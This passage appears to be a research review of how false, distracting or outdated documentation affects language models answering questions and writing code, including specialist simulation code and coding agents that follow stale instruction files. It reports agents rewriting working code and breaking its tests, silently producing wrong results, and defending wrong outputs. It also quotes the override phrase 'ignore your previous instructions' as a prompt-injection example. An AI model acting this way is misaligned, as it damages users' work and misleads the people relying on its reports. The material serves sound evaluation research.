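All the claims that counted towards accuracy were false, so a model was correct only if it answered "Refuted". A model that gave a different answer because it found no refutation in an altered article was arguably doing what the prompt asked. The drop in accuracy therefore measures how closely the models followed the evidence, which is also what matters for a system that writes code from documentation.

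### Unhelpful documents in code tasks

Studies of code have more often tested documents that are accurate but don't help with the task. In *Towards Understanding Retrieval Accuracy and Prompt Quality in RAG Systems*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama short Python tasks that used common libraries. To find the right documents for each task, they extracted the function names from the reference solution and matched them to a collection of 70,956 API documents. They classed unhelpful documents as "distracting" if these resembled the request and "irrelevant" if they didn't.

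| Documents in the prompt | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Right documents | 50.7% |
| None | 46.1% |
| Distracting documents | 38.1% |
| Text from another domain | 50.7% |

Distracting documents were worse than none, probably because a page about a similar function looks usable. An outdated page resembles the right one more closely, so a model is probably even less likely to ignore it.

In the last row, text with no connection to the task helped as much as the right documentation. Zhao and colleagues call this a "magic word" effect, and found that it did not grow with the length of the text. Some of the benefit that other studies attribute to documentation might therefore come from changing the form of the prompt. However, both models are old, and newer ones may not behave this way.

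In further tests that included GPT-4o-mini, Zhao and colleagues started with all the right documents and replaced them with distracting ones in steps of 20%. The table shows the lowest share of right documents at which each model did better than with no documents on three sets of tasks, CoNaLa, DS1000 and PNE.

| Model | CoNaLa | DS1000 | PNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 13B | 80% | 80% | Never |
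| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 60% |

In five of the nine cases, retrieval helped only when every right document was present, or did not help at all. One reason is that even the right documents caused some failures. On 3% to 13% of the coding tasks, depending on the model and the task set, the model succeeded alone but failed with the right documents. One task was to find the date seven days ago. Given the pages for `now` and `timedelta`, the model called `now()` without importing the module it belongs to. Without the pages, it wrote the import and the program worked.

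None of these documents was false, so the study can't show whether false documents do more harm to code than distracting ones. The closest evidence comes from the altered API pages that Chen and colleagues tested, where most false statements did little damage because the rest of the page was still correct.

### Whether a knowledgeable model is protected

In the results from Yang and colleagues, models that scored higher without documents were not necessarily better at rejecting false ones. Qwen3-32B scored 4.5 points higher than Opus 4.6 without documents, but 45 points lower with factual corruption. Sonnet 4 had the best score without documents, but corruption lowered its score far more than it lowered that of Opus 4.6.

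An Anthropic model generated the errors, which might have made them easier for Anthropic's other models to recognise. That can't be the whole explanation, because Sonnet 4 is also from Anthropic and fell to 52%. The cause remains unknown, since there were only five models and they differ in size, training and the interface used to run them.

The scores without documents may also be unreliable. Opus 4.6 surprisingly scored eight points below the older Sonnet 4. The scoring program took the first A, B, C or D in each response as the answer, so it may have recorded the wrong answer for some longer responses.

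A medical benchmark with newer models supports the same conclusion. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 model configurations on 10,932 multiple-choice questions, first as written and then with one false sentence added in support of a wrong option. Average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, set to reason at length, had the highest accuracy on the original questions, 83.5%, but abandoned 65% of its right answers after the false sentence was added. GPT-5.4 started at 81.3% and abandoned 36%.

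False sentences attributed to an authority, such as a clinical guideline, overturned 69.5% of right answers, and those that invented an exception to a rule overturned 64.1%. Software documentation resembles these claims because it comes from an official source and consists largely of rules and exceptions.

A model tends to resist false documents better on subjects it knows than on subjects it doesn't. In Lai and Huang's news experiment, GPT-5.1 repeated far fewer planted answers about events it could have learned about in training. But a high score without documents doesn't show that one model will resist false documents better than another, so a team choosing a model for an unreliable knowledge base would have to test the candidates with wrong documents.

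### One, two or three corrupted passages

The number of wrong documents in the prompt also matters. Fasolino (2026) measured this in *In RAG We Trust?*, using a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B and questions about well-known facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The model received three passages for each question. A program tried to corrupt up to three of them by swapping a name, changing a number or inserting a "not", and recorded which edits it managed to make.

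The "fooled rate" in the table is the share of answers that were right with clean passages and stopped being right after the corruption.

| Passages corrupted | Fooled rate | 95% interval | Answers repeating a false detail | Answers declining to commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0–1.3% | 0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 25.0–47.6% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 40.1–66.5% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 51.5–92.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

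The first corrupted passage caused about half of the total damage. The name "fooled rate" is somewhat misleading because the rate also counts refusals. With three corrupted passages, the model declined to commit in most cases and repeated a false detail in only 15%. In more than half of the cases where it repeated a false detail, it also declined to commit.

The prompt strongly affected these figures because it instructed the model to answer only from the passages. With no passages, the model answered 83.7% of the questions correctly, but with accurate but off-topic passages, it declined to answer in all 147 cases. Even with clean retrieved passages, it scored 77.6%, lower than with none. With a looser prompt, the model might be misled less often because it could use what it learned in training.

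The experiment was also small, with 37 distinct questions. The program could change a number only in a passage that contained one, so how many edits it made depended partly on the text. The questions with three corrupted passages are therefore not quite the same as those with one.

Fasolino withdrew several claims from an earlier published version of this experiment. A rounding rule in the original program always corrupted at least one passage, so the supposedly clean baseline contained a false one. The earlier paper had also ranked swapped names as the most harmful change and inserted negations as the least, but the ranking compared different amounts of corruption. Fasolino counted the actual edits and found that the program had changed numbers in all three passages in only 6% of the cases where it was supposed to, compared with 37% for negations. Other studies that corrupt documents automatically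 could have the same problem if they don't check what was changed.

In a second experiment, the amount of false text mattered less. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, took 74 questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly without documents and supplied three passages with each. GPT-4o then failed to answer 38% of the questions correctly when none of the passages were false, 42% when one was, 46% when two were, and 57% when all three were.

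Most of the loss occurred even with supposedly accurate passages, which came from an automatic Wikipedia search and may have lacked the answer. The largest increase came when no accurate passage remained, whereas in Fasolino's experiment the first false passage did the most damage. Each of the two smaller increases was only about three questions, so neither study gives a reliable rule for how harm grows with each wrong document.

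### The break-even share

Retrieval can still be worthwhile when some documents are wrong, if the right ones help enough to make up for them. Suppose that a share w of requests receives a wrong document and the rest receive a right one. Let p0 be the pass rate with no documents, p1 the pass rate with right documents and pw the pass rate with wrong ones. Then:

average pass rate with retrieval = (1 − w) × p1 + w × pw

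Retrieval helps as long as this average is higher than p0. Solving for w gives the break-even share:

w < (p1 − p0) / (p1 − pw)

Each correct document gains p1 − p0 on average, each wrong one loses p0 − pw, and retrieval breaks even when total gains equal total losses.

The exam questions, the experiment with outdated code and a study of health questions provide the figures needed to calculate a break-even share. The health study, *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026), tested six small open models on 920 yes/no questions, each with one web page that supported the right answer and one that contradicted it. None of these studies reports a break-even share, so the last column below is a new calculation from their published results. For the exam questions, "wrong" means factual corruption.

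| Model and task | No documents | Gain from right documents (points) | Loss from wrong documents (points) | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six open models, health questions | 82.4% | 9.2 | 39.9 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B, exams | 83.1% | 16.9 | 53.2 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, exams | 86.7% | 12.7 | 34.5 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek R1, exams | 77.1% | 22.8 | 26.7 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, exams | 42.3% | 56.3 | 15.1 | 0.79 |
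| Claude Opus 4.6, exams | 78.6% | 21.1 | 3.9 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, changed functions | 5.9% | 94.1 | 5.9 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, changed functions | 5.9% | 82.4 | 0 | 1.00 |

A wrong document hurts Qwen3-32B's code about three times as much as a right one helps it, so retrieval stops helping overall once about a quarter of requests get wrong documents.

The three lowest shares are in the rows with the highest scores without documents. A wrong document can only spoil an answer the model would have got right without it, so the loss cannot exceed p0 and can be largest on familiar tasks. Jain and colleagues found the same pattern with off-topic documents about common and rare cloud functions.

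Llama 3.1 8B and Opus 4.6 have similar break-even shares for different reasons. Llama followed the false documents almost completely, but its score without documents was already so low that it lost only 15 points. Opus scored much higher without documents and did not follow most of the false ones.

The share can also exceed one, which means that wrong documents are better than none even if every request gets a wrong document. This happened with the numeric typos in the exam articles and with the altered API pages that Chen and colleagues tested on less common libraries. In both cases, much of the documents' content was still correct.

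The exact break-even shares depend heavily on the inputs. The clean exam articles stated the answer outright, which real documentation seldom does. If clean documents had raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy only to 90%, its break-even share would have been 0.11. If Opus 4.6 could in fact answer 90% of the questions without documents, its share would drop from 0.84 to 0.39. The figure for Qwen2.5-Coder is based on 17 tasks, so its pass rate without documents could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 27%. That uncertainty alone would put its break-even share between 0.73 and 0.99.

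The formula also assumes that wrong documents are spread evenly over familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Outdated documentation for a popular library may do less harm than the formula predicts, because the model often learned the same old version and would have made the same mistake without the document. This does not apply to a false statement about a function that has not changed, because the model would probably have been right without it.

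Finally, a pass rate counts every failure equally. A false unit on the `ship_cost` page leads to a wrong price, while having no page would probably lead to an error message. Each counts as one failure, but the wrong price could cost the delivery company far more. A team that gave more weight to silent errors like the wrong price would get a lower break-even share.

### Right and wrong documents in the same prompt

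A retriever usually returns several documents, some of which may be right and others wrong. The break-even formula does not cover such mixtures, because it assumes that the documents for each request are either all right or all wrong.

When Han and colleagues gave the models the right and wrong web pages together, average accuracy was 82.5% with the right page first and 71.4% with the wrong page first. Following one page at random would have given 67%, halfway between the scores for each page alone. Adding the right page therefore undid much of the harm, but even with the right page first, the models did no better than with no documents.

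Reversing the order changed 11% to 25% of the answers, depending on the model. Weng and colleagues found no effect of order on the number of outdated calls. But a difference of 11 points would amount to only about two of their 17 tasks, so their experiment could easily have missed it.

In the exam benchmark's mixed condition, the models scored between 75% and 95% even though 79% of the retrieved documents were corrupted. These scores are less reassuring than they look, because the documents with typos or off-topic text still gave the right answer. If all four kinds of error were equally common, only about 40% of the retrieved documents stated a wrong answer, and half of those also contained the right one.

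That 40% allows a rough check of the break-even shares. Qwen3-32B and Sonnet 4 have shares below 0.40, and both did slightly worse with the mixed documents than with none. The other three models have shares above 0.40 and did better with the mixed documents. The formula correctly predicts whether retrieval helped each model, but it underestimates their scores. If each request had received only one kind of document, in the same proportions, Qwen3-32B would have scored about 73%. It scored 81.6%, and the other models scored three to nine points above their equivalent predictions.

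An average can also hide new errors. In a second test on the medical benchmark, Zhou and colleagues added a supporting sentence to every option, true for the right option and false for the others. Average accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as the 71.1% without added sentences. Yet 18.7% of the answers that had been right became wrong, while other answers that had been wrong became right. A software team that looked only at its overall pass rate might likewise see no change after adding documents of doubtful accuracy, even though tasks that used to pass had started to fail.

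Which case applies depends on how a knowledge base goes out of date. If nobody has added the new page for a function, every search returns the old one, and the break-even formula is a fair approximation. If the new page is there but nobody deleted the old one, the model may receive both and have a chance to choose the right one.

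## Tasks that need specialist knowledge

Wrong documentation could do more harm in specialist code, such as programs that simulate an electricity grid or a crystal, than in everyday programming. A model has probably seen less of this code in training, so it knows less that would help it correct a false page. Chen and colleagues attributed part of their models' tolerance for errors to prior knowledge of functions, which would help less with an unfamiliar library. The user may also miss the mistake. Most people would question a price of 900 dollars for a 3 kg parcel, but few could say whether the lowest voltage in a 200-node grid should be 99% or 93% of its nominal value.

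On the other hand, a model that fails most specialist tasks without documents has little to lose from false ones.

No known experiment directly tests how wrong documentation affects the scientific, engineering or hardware code that models write. To test this, researchers would have to falsify the documentation for a specialist library, have models write code from it, and then run the code or ask experts to grade it. The nearest evidence comes from studies that used accurate documentation, and from one in which researchers varied the accuracy of the specification that models used to correct their code.

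### Code for electricity grids

*Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation* (Wu, Wang and Fan, 2026) tests language models on pandapower, a Python library for simulating electricity grids. Each of the 2,000 tasks has a single value as its answer. In one, the language model must double a transformer, disconnect a line, calculate the power flow in a simulated Illinois grid and report the lowest voltage. The right answer is 0.9861 times the nominal voltage.

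The researchers first measured what each model knew about the library's 275 documented functions and classes. They tested whether it could tell real names from invented ones, recall the required parameters, explain what a function does and write a short program that calls it. Of the nine open models with at least 7 billion parameters, eight scored above 0.90 out of 1 on explaining functions, but none reached 0.50 on writing programs that call them. A model with these scores might notice a page that misdescribes a function's purpose, but it would probably miss a wrong parameter name.

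The table shows how often ten open models gave the right answer on the first attempt, on average.

| Documentation in the prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 5.8% |
| Function names only | 9.0% |
| Ordinary retrieval by shared words (BM25) | 11.0% |
| Ordinary retrieval by similarity of meaning | 12.1% |
| Passages selected for the task and the model | 36.7% |
| All passages on the functions the task seems to need | 38.1% |

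The selected passages came from a system that predicts which functions a task needs and favours the details the model has learned least well. It can also add short prepared notes, for example on the layout of result tables, so better retrieval may not explain the whole gain. Error messages were a poor substitute for documentation, as three rounds of repair without documents raised the average only from 5.8% to 11.7%.

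Accurate but incomplete documentation sometimes hurt performance. Function names without explanations lowered the score of Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models tested, from 13.5% to 4.2%.

These results support the argument that a model has little to lose on specialist tasks. Even if every wrong document reduced the average score to zero, retrieval would still help until about 84% of requests received a wrong document (the break-even share). But a pass rate does not show how a program fails. Without documents, the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder gave the right answer in 15% of its first attempts and a wrong answer in about 14%, and the other 71% stopped with an error. If a wrong document made some of those failed programs run and return a believable but wrong number, the pass rate would not change, but the failure would be harder to notice.

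Wu and colleagues used official documentation that matched the installed version of pandapower. They note that real documentation may be out of date or ambiguous, but they did not test the effect.

Wu and colleagues found a problem with withholding documentation from a model that seems to know a library. In a trial with OpenDSS, an electrical grid simulator, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder correctly recalled 72 of 76 function paths when asked about them one at a time, so the system gave it few names and signatures. When the model had to write complete programs for control devices, 17 of 18 failed because they called something that did not exist, such as `Tap` instead of `TapNumber`. With ordinary retrieval, six failed this way. All 18 ran after the researchers changed the system to give priority to the names and signatures of all the functions needed. A system that retrieves documentation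 selectively would therefore need to test the model's knowledge on something similar to the real task.

### Ten calls in a row

Specialist work often requires many calls, each depending on the ones before it. In *MatClaw*, Zhang and Yakobson (2026) describe an agent that writes and runs Python to simulate materials. To measure how much retrieval helps, they gave Gemini 3.0 Flash multiple-choice questions about two Python libraries and the documentation of VASP, a program for quantum-mechanical simulations.

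The last two columns below are a new calculation from their results. They show the chance of getting ten independent questions right in a row, which is the accuracy raised to the tenth power.

| Subject of the questions | No retrieval | With retrieval | Ten in a row, no retrieval | Ten in a row, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pymatgen, a popular library | 90.0% | 98.7% | 35% | 88% |
| VASP documentation | 85.8% | 99.4% | 22% | 94% |
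| jobflow-remote, a niche library | 76.3% | 97.3% | 7% | 76% |

The error rate without retrieval therefore ranged from 10% to 24%, depending on the library. Zhang and Yakobson also give a range of 5% to 30%, depending on the type of question. The chance of ten right answers in a row would be 60% at a 5% error rate and 3% at a 30% error rate.

Retrieval added 21 points for the niche library and about nine for the popular one, so the model relied on it more where its own knowledge was weaker. False documentation would also have more influence there. If one in ten documents about jobflow-remote were wrong and the model always followed the wrong ones, accuracy per call would fall from 97.3% to about 88%, and the chance of ten correct calls would fall from 76% to 27%.

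The multiplication is probably too pessimistic for errors that stop the program, since MatClaw usually corrected these within one or two further steps in the demonstrations. It fits errors that raise no message, because nothing prompts the agent to go back. Multiple-choice questions are also easier than writing code, since the right answer is among the options.

### Specialist libraries that models already know

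Documentation matters less when a specialist library is well known, as with Qiskit, which programmers use to build and run quantum circuits. In *Revisiting Quantum Code Generation*, Novo, Bastidas-Jossa and colleagues (2026) gave 15 general-purpose models 151 Qiskit tasks and ran unit tests on the code. The best models solved almost 70% without documents. With retrieval, eight models scored higher, five scored lower and two scored the same, and no score changed by more than five percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 68.9% to 70.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 69.5% to 64.9%.

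Adding accurate material to the knowledge base could make results worse. In preliminary tests with OpenAI models, Novo and colleagues consistently got better results with Qiskit's core source code alone than with a larger collection that added four related projects, including ones for chemistry and machine learning, although the paper gives no figures. Retrieving four passages also worked better than retrieving ten or more. *Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that a few snippets chosen for the task consistently gave better results than the full documentation or code base.

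These comparisons vary relevance, not accuracy. The Qiskit knowledge base combined documentation for version 2.0 with source code from version 2.2, so some pages may have been slightly out of date, but Novo and colleagues did not measure whether this mattered.

Documentation may also add little when a model needs information that is only in the data it works with. Hellin and colleagues tested two models on digital building plans and found that documentation of a Python library helped only the weaker one. The plans came from different design programs, so the width of a door might appear as `Width`, `Rough Width`, `NominalWidth` or, in German plans, `Breite (B)`. A model had to look at each plan to find the right name.

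Hellin and colleagues think the stronger model did not need the documentation because it could run code, look at the result and try again. When it could run code only once, its score without documentation fell from 56.0% to 19.1%. A false page about the library might therefore do the model little harm, since a failed call would reveal the error. But the researchers point out that this library is mature and probably common in training data, and that even strong models may need documentation for less familiar software.

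Expertise in a subject is separate from familiarity with the software used for it. Quantum circuits are a specialist subject, but Qiskit is a public library with a large body of example code. Working with a utility company's private grid library would require both kinds of knowledge, and a model would have to learn the library almost entirely from its documentation.

### Errors that run and give a wrong number

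In molecular dynamics, which simulates the motion of atoms in small time steps, the size of an error can determine whether anyone notices it. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) gives the example of a simulation that should use steps of 2 femtoseconds (1 femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds). A step of 1 femtosecond does no significant harm, and a step of 10 crashes the simulation immediately. A step of 3 lets the simulation finish but makes the thermodynamic results wrong. A small mistake in a documented default could therefore be more dangerous than a large one, because no crash would reveal it.

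Models make such errors even without false documents. *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages* (2026) examined scripts for LAMMPS, a molecular dynamics program. Several models set a projectile's speed to 2000, apparently meaning metres per second, but the chosen unit system uses ångströms per picosecond, so the projectile would travel 100 times too fast. Many scripts also set the spacing of atoms in a crystal to 1 ångström, a generic value with no physical basis. Documentation with a wrong unit would reinforce a mistake models already tend to make.

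In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how common these errors are in MOOSE, a platform for simulating physical processes such as heat flow. A MOOSE input file lists the terms of the equations to solve, so a program can read the equations from the file and compare them with an expert's version. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash each wrote files for 220 requests. Of the files that ran, 41% to 60% differed from the expert's version in at least one way, depending on the model. For the newer GPT-6 Sol, the figure was 68%.

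Most of these departures changed the result. Song and colleagues compared solutions for a subset of the cases. Of the 63 files with a departure, 56 gave a solution that differed from the expert's by more than 1%, compared with six of the 48 files that passed every check. The requests described the physics correctly, so these rates show how often specialist code can be silently wrong even without false documentation.

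The studies of specialist libraries differ in whether they could detect such errors.

| Subject | How researchers graded the output | Wrong numbers detected? |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity grids | Ran the program and compared its answer with the right one | Yes, but not a right number from the wrong analysis |
| Quantum circuits | Ran unit tests | Only where a test covers the error |
| Materials libraries | Marked multiple-choice questions | No, because no code ran |
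| Building plans | A language model compared the final answer with the right one | Yes |
| MOOSE simulations | Compared the equations with an expert's version | Yes, including wrong equations behind a plausible result |

A program can return the expected number without doing the analysis the user requested. Wu and colleagues checked grid programs that had returned the expected answer, with two power-systems engineers reviewing the doubtful ones, and estimated that about one in five had this problem. Some used the wrong network or left out a change the user had asked for. Accurate documentation reduced the problem. When the full method, which included documentation, and plain repair both returned the expected number, the full method's program had done the right analysis in 88% of cases and plain repair's in 66%.

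A specialist would catch some of these mistakes, but an agent working alone often would not. In one MatClaw demonstration, the agent had to find the temperature at which a material loses its ferroelectric order (a built-in electrical alignment). It reported 230 ± 35 kelvin. Its data showed the order increasing between 300 and 350 kelvin, which is physically implausible and a sign that the simulations had been too short. After Zhang and Yakobson told it to check for this first, it reported 261 ± 10 kelvin. *PRBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents reproduce physics papers, likewise found that agents almost never reasoned back from an anomalous output to its cause.

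Asking the agent to explain itself may not help a newcomer. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) describes agents that defended a wrong MOOSE result with sophisticated, consistent arguments and answered further questions only with more justification. Research summarised in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that explanations make people rely more on an AI's recommendations even when the explanations are wrong. An agent that had read a false page could also cite it, which would make its explanation more convincing.

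Automatic checks cut silent failures from 42% to 1.5% across 134 cases in 12 fields, according to *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (2026). These checks apply standard mathematical tests, such as whether the time step is small enough for a stable calculation. They would probably be less effective against a false constant from a manual, because a simulation can be numerically sound and still describe the wrong material. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing fusion-energy code with experimental measurements or known solutions, then having an independent person review it. The comparison can expose a false constant because the measurements and solutions do not come from the same manual.

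### Repairing code to match a wrong specification

Song and colleagues also ran an experiment that nearly tests the effect of wrong documentation on specialist code. Their checking program lists every difference between a MOOSE file and a specification of the intended physics, and a model then revises the file once. In ordinary use there is no expert specification, so the model writes one from the user's request before the check and may misread the request.

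The researchers compared this method with a self-check, in which the model reviewed the same file without the list. When models had written the specification themselves, the list helped some and hurt others. The disagreements it listed between the file and the specification were real, but sometimes the file was right, and the model then changed correct code to match the specification's error.

Song and colleagues then corrected the specifications step by step. The list did better relative to the self-check with each correction, and for all three models in this test it went from worse than the self-check to better. With an expert's specification, the list beat the self-check for all four models tested. The starting files were the same throughout, so the change must be due to the accuracy of the specification.

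LeVine and colleagues found a similar effect with general-purpose tools, where a checklist built from wrong parameter names made programs worse. The MOOSE result suggests that this also happens in specialist code, where a faulty simulation may still run. However, the errors were the models' own misreadings rather than mistakes in a manual, and the specification described the problem to solve, not the software. A list of differences also puts more pressure on a model to change its code than one page among several in a prompt does.

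### False evidence in medicine

Researchers have tested false documents more directly in expert question answering, especially in medicine. These tests show how readily models accept false specialist facts, but unlike coding tasks, they don't require the model to produce something that runs.

ClashEval, the 2024 benchmark that De Bosschere and colleagues later adapted for NumPy, contains more than 1,200 questions in six areas, including drug dosages, sports records and place names. It altered the answer in a reference text, sometimes slightly and sometimes absurdly, and tested six models, including GPT-4o. The models replaced a correct answer with the false one more than 60% of the time. This was less likely when the false value was far from the truth, and more likely when the models had low confidence in their original answer.

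Both patterns matter for specialist code. A model is more often unsure about a niche library, and a program can still run to completion with a slightly wrong constant. But the models in ClashEval are old, and the benchmark mixes specialist facts with general ones, so its overall rate is weak evidence of how models handle specialist facts.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence in the Health Domain*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) gave models helpful, harmful and deliberately misleading documents about common health questions. Misleading documents substantially reduced agreement with the medical evidence, but models were much more reliable when they also had helpful documents. Han and colleagues later found that helpful documents similarly offset part of the harm in six small models.

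The medical benchmark by Zhou, Zou and colleagues shows that the problem persists in models from 2026. Those models' scores had room to fall a long way because the models were already good at medical questions. With an unfamiliar simulation library, the same models might lose fewer points but still return more wrong numbers that nobody notices.

In science too, agents that perform better on clean inputs are not reliably better at handling faulty ones. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) tested agents on scientific tasks with faulty inputs, such as an invalid premise. Agents often continued as if nothing were wrong while their reliability fell, and some of the better performers lost more reliability than weaker ones.

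## Whether coding agents correct wrong documentation by reading the code

In most of the experiments so far, the model had access only to the documents in its prompt. A coding agent can also open the source code and run the tests, so it could find an error in the documentation before it affects the work. Arman and Molybog found that accurate descriptions add little when an agent can read the code. Wrong descriptions can still do harm, because experiments from 2026 show that agents often follow the description when it disagrees with the code.

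### Instruction files that contradict the code

For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects. Each had three to eight working modules, a passing test suite, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. To add the feature, an agent had to make four or five choices, each between a coding convention that the existing code consistently used and a different one that the instruction file prescribed. For each of the 16 kinds of choice, each convention was sometimes the one in the code and sometimes the one in the instruction file, so a model's general preference for one convention could not explain the results.

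In one task, the instruction file called for `print`, which writes messages straight to the screen, but the existing modules used `logging`, a Python module for filtering and storing messages. Claude Code read the modules and pointed out the difference in its final reply, but still used `print` in the new code.

Xu and Wu tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol. Each agent worked on every project twice without further guidance and twice with a sentence that gave the existing code precedence, for a total of 320 runs.

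| | Claude Code | Claude Code, code first | Codex CLI | Codex CLI, code first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Runs that passed the tests | 100% | 100% | 78.8% | 100% |

Without the extra sentence, 90.1% of the two agents' choices matched the stale file. Claude Code nearly always noticed that the file and the code disagreed, but it treated the code as wrong. One of its replies listed modules that "go against CLAUDE.md". It followed the file less than half of the time only for choices about money and configuration.

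Codex CLI seldom mentioned the conflict. In 20 of its 80 runs, it rewrote working code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines from nine existing files. When Xu and Wu restored and ran the project's original tests, the tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs. In one of the 17, the agent replaced an enumeration (a fixed set of named values) called `Column` with plain strings, so the tests could no longer import `Column`.

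### A stale standard compared with none

Earlier in 2026, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, found the same behaviour with a written coding standard. They put ten rules in `STYLE.md` and supplied existing code that broke either four or all ten of them. In all 39 trials, the agents followed the standard wherever the code conflicted with it.

The agents followed the standard even when it prescribed the worse practice. For example, when the standard called for storing money as floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors, the agents did so even though the existing code used whole cents. Good judgement about code therefore can't explain why they followed the standard in the other trials.

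In a second experiment, the existing code always demonstrated the better practice, and only the standard varied.

| Written standard | Decisions that used the better practice |
|---|---|
| Agrees with the code | 100% |
| None | 33% |
| Prescribes the worse practice | 0% |

Each condition had ten trials of twelve tasks. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that a team should delete an outdated standard rather than leave it in place. Agents with no standard copied the existing code's practices only a third of the time (middle row), so the code was a weak guide by itself.

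Deleting a document is riskier when the code doesn't contain the same information. In another experiment, Mohammadi and colleagues removed values that the work required and that appeared nowhere else. Claude Opus, running in Claude Code, reported in all eight trials that it could not proceed. GPT-5 in Codex CLI never reported this and produced a wrong result each time.

### Why agents follow the file

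Xu and Wu attribute the behaviour to how the instruction file and the code reach the model. Claude Code places the file in a user message, with a note that its contents "OVERRIDE any default behavior". Codex CLI also places the file in a user message, but without such a note. The code reaches the model only when the agent opens a file and the tool returns lines such as `logger.info("received %d of %s at %s", quantity, sku, location)`.

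Developers train models to prioritize instructions from the system and the user over text returned by tools. They do this to prevent prompt injection, in which a web page or file contains a command such as "ignore your previous instructions". According to Xu and Wu, the same training makes models prioritize an outdated line in the instruction file over current code.

To test this, they instructed the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when code and documentation disagree, and to report each inconsistency. They added this as one sentence in the user's instruction file, which applies to all of that user's projects. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%.

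That result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because an agent would probably follow a clear instruction to prefer the code no matter why it had preferred the file before. A stronger test would put the same outdated text in tool output and see whether agents still followed it.

The experiments with `STYLE.md` come closer to that test and count somewhat against the explanation. Neither Claude Code nor Codex CLI normally loads a file of that name at the start of a session, so the agents presumably opened it with a tool, as they did the code. They still followed it every time. However, the tasks seem to have told them to reread the standard, which would have made it partly an instruction. Wording may matter too, because "use `print`" is phrased as a command, unlike a line of code. Mohammadi and colleagues do not identify the cause.

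### When the code is the outdated source

The extra sentence works because the instruction file was the outdated source in all 40 projects. If a team instead wrote a new rule to replace `print` with `logging` before changing the code, an agent would see the same kind of disagreement. With the extra sentence, it would probably copy the old code about as often as it copied the current code in the experiment. Its final reply should still mention the conflict, so a person who read it could correct the mistake.

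Such cases are fairly common. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) checked 184 dependency rules, which state what each part of a program may import, against the code of 115 open-source projects. The code already broke at least 33 of the rules (18%) on the day they were written. For 26 of these, all the offending code was older than the project's first instruction file.

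One rule told agents not to import MUI, a library of interface components, because the team was removing it. The code still imported MUI in 132 places when the team wrote the rule, and in 74 when Ghimire and Damian took their snapshot. An agent that followed the code over the rule could easily have added another import. Ghimire and Damian suggest that such a rule should state the goal, the current exceptions and the direction of change. Nobody seems to have tested whether agents handle rules written this way better.

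### Outdated commands and paths

Code that uses `print` runs as well as code that uses `logging`, so an agent that follows an outdated convention about which to use gets no error message. An outdated command or file path, however, fails when the agent tries it.

In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied three instructions that had become outdated in real projects: a test command, the location of some code, and a procedure for adding a component. They gave agents 22 small bugs to fix, with the instruction left stale, corrected or removed, and analysed 732 runs.

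The test command came from pyflow, a tool for analysing Python code. Its instruction file listed `pytest tests/ifds`, but the developers had moved those tests to `tests/analysis/ifds` in July 2026. In one example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 fixed the bug and ran the documented command, which found no tests. The agent had passed the output through `tail`, a program that shows only the last lines, so the shell reported success. The agent read the output and verified the fix on its third attempt, whereas it needed only one attempt with the corrected command.

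Agents used the stale test command in 78 of 80 runs and the stale procedure in about two thirds. They never used the stale location, because none of the tasks required it. They fixed the bug in nearly every run regardless of the instruction. The only measurable extra work was for Sonnet 5.5 with the stale test command, where it made about two more tool calls per run, or a third more, than with the corrected command. In 19 of its 40 runs with the stale command, its first check of the fix ran no tests. A less careful agent might then have reported success without testing the fix.

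No agent corrected the instruction file, so every later session would encounter the same error. Deleting the instruction helped less than correcting it. When the file contained no test command, Sonnet 5.5 used no fewer tool calls than with the stale version, because it first had to find the right command. The advice to delete outdated text is therefore better for conventions than for commands.

### How often instruction files go unrevised

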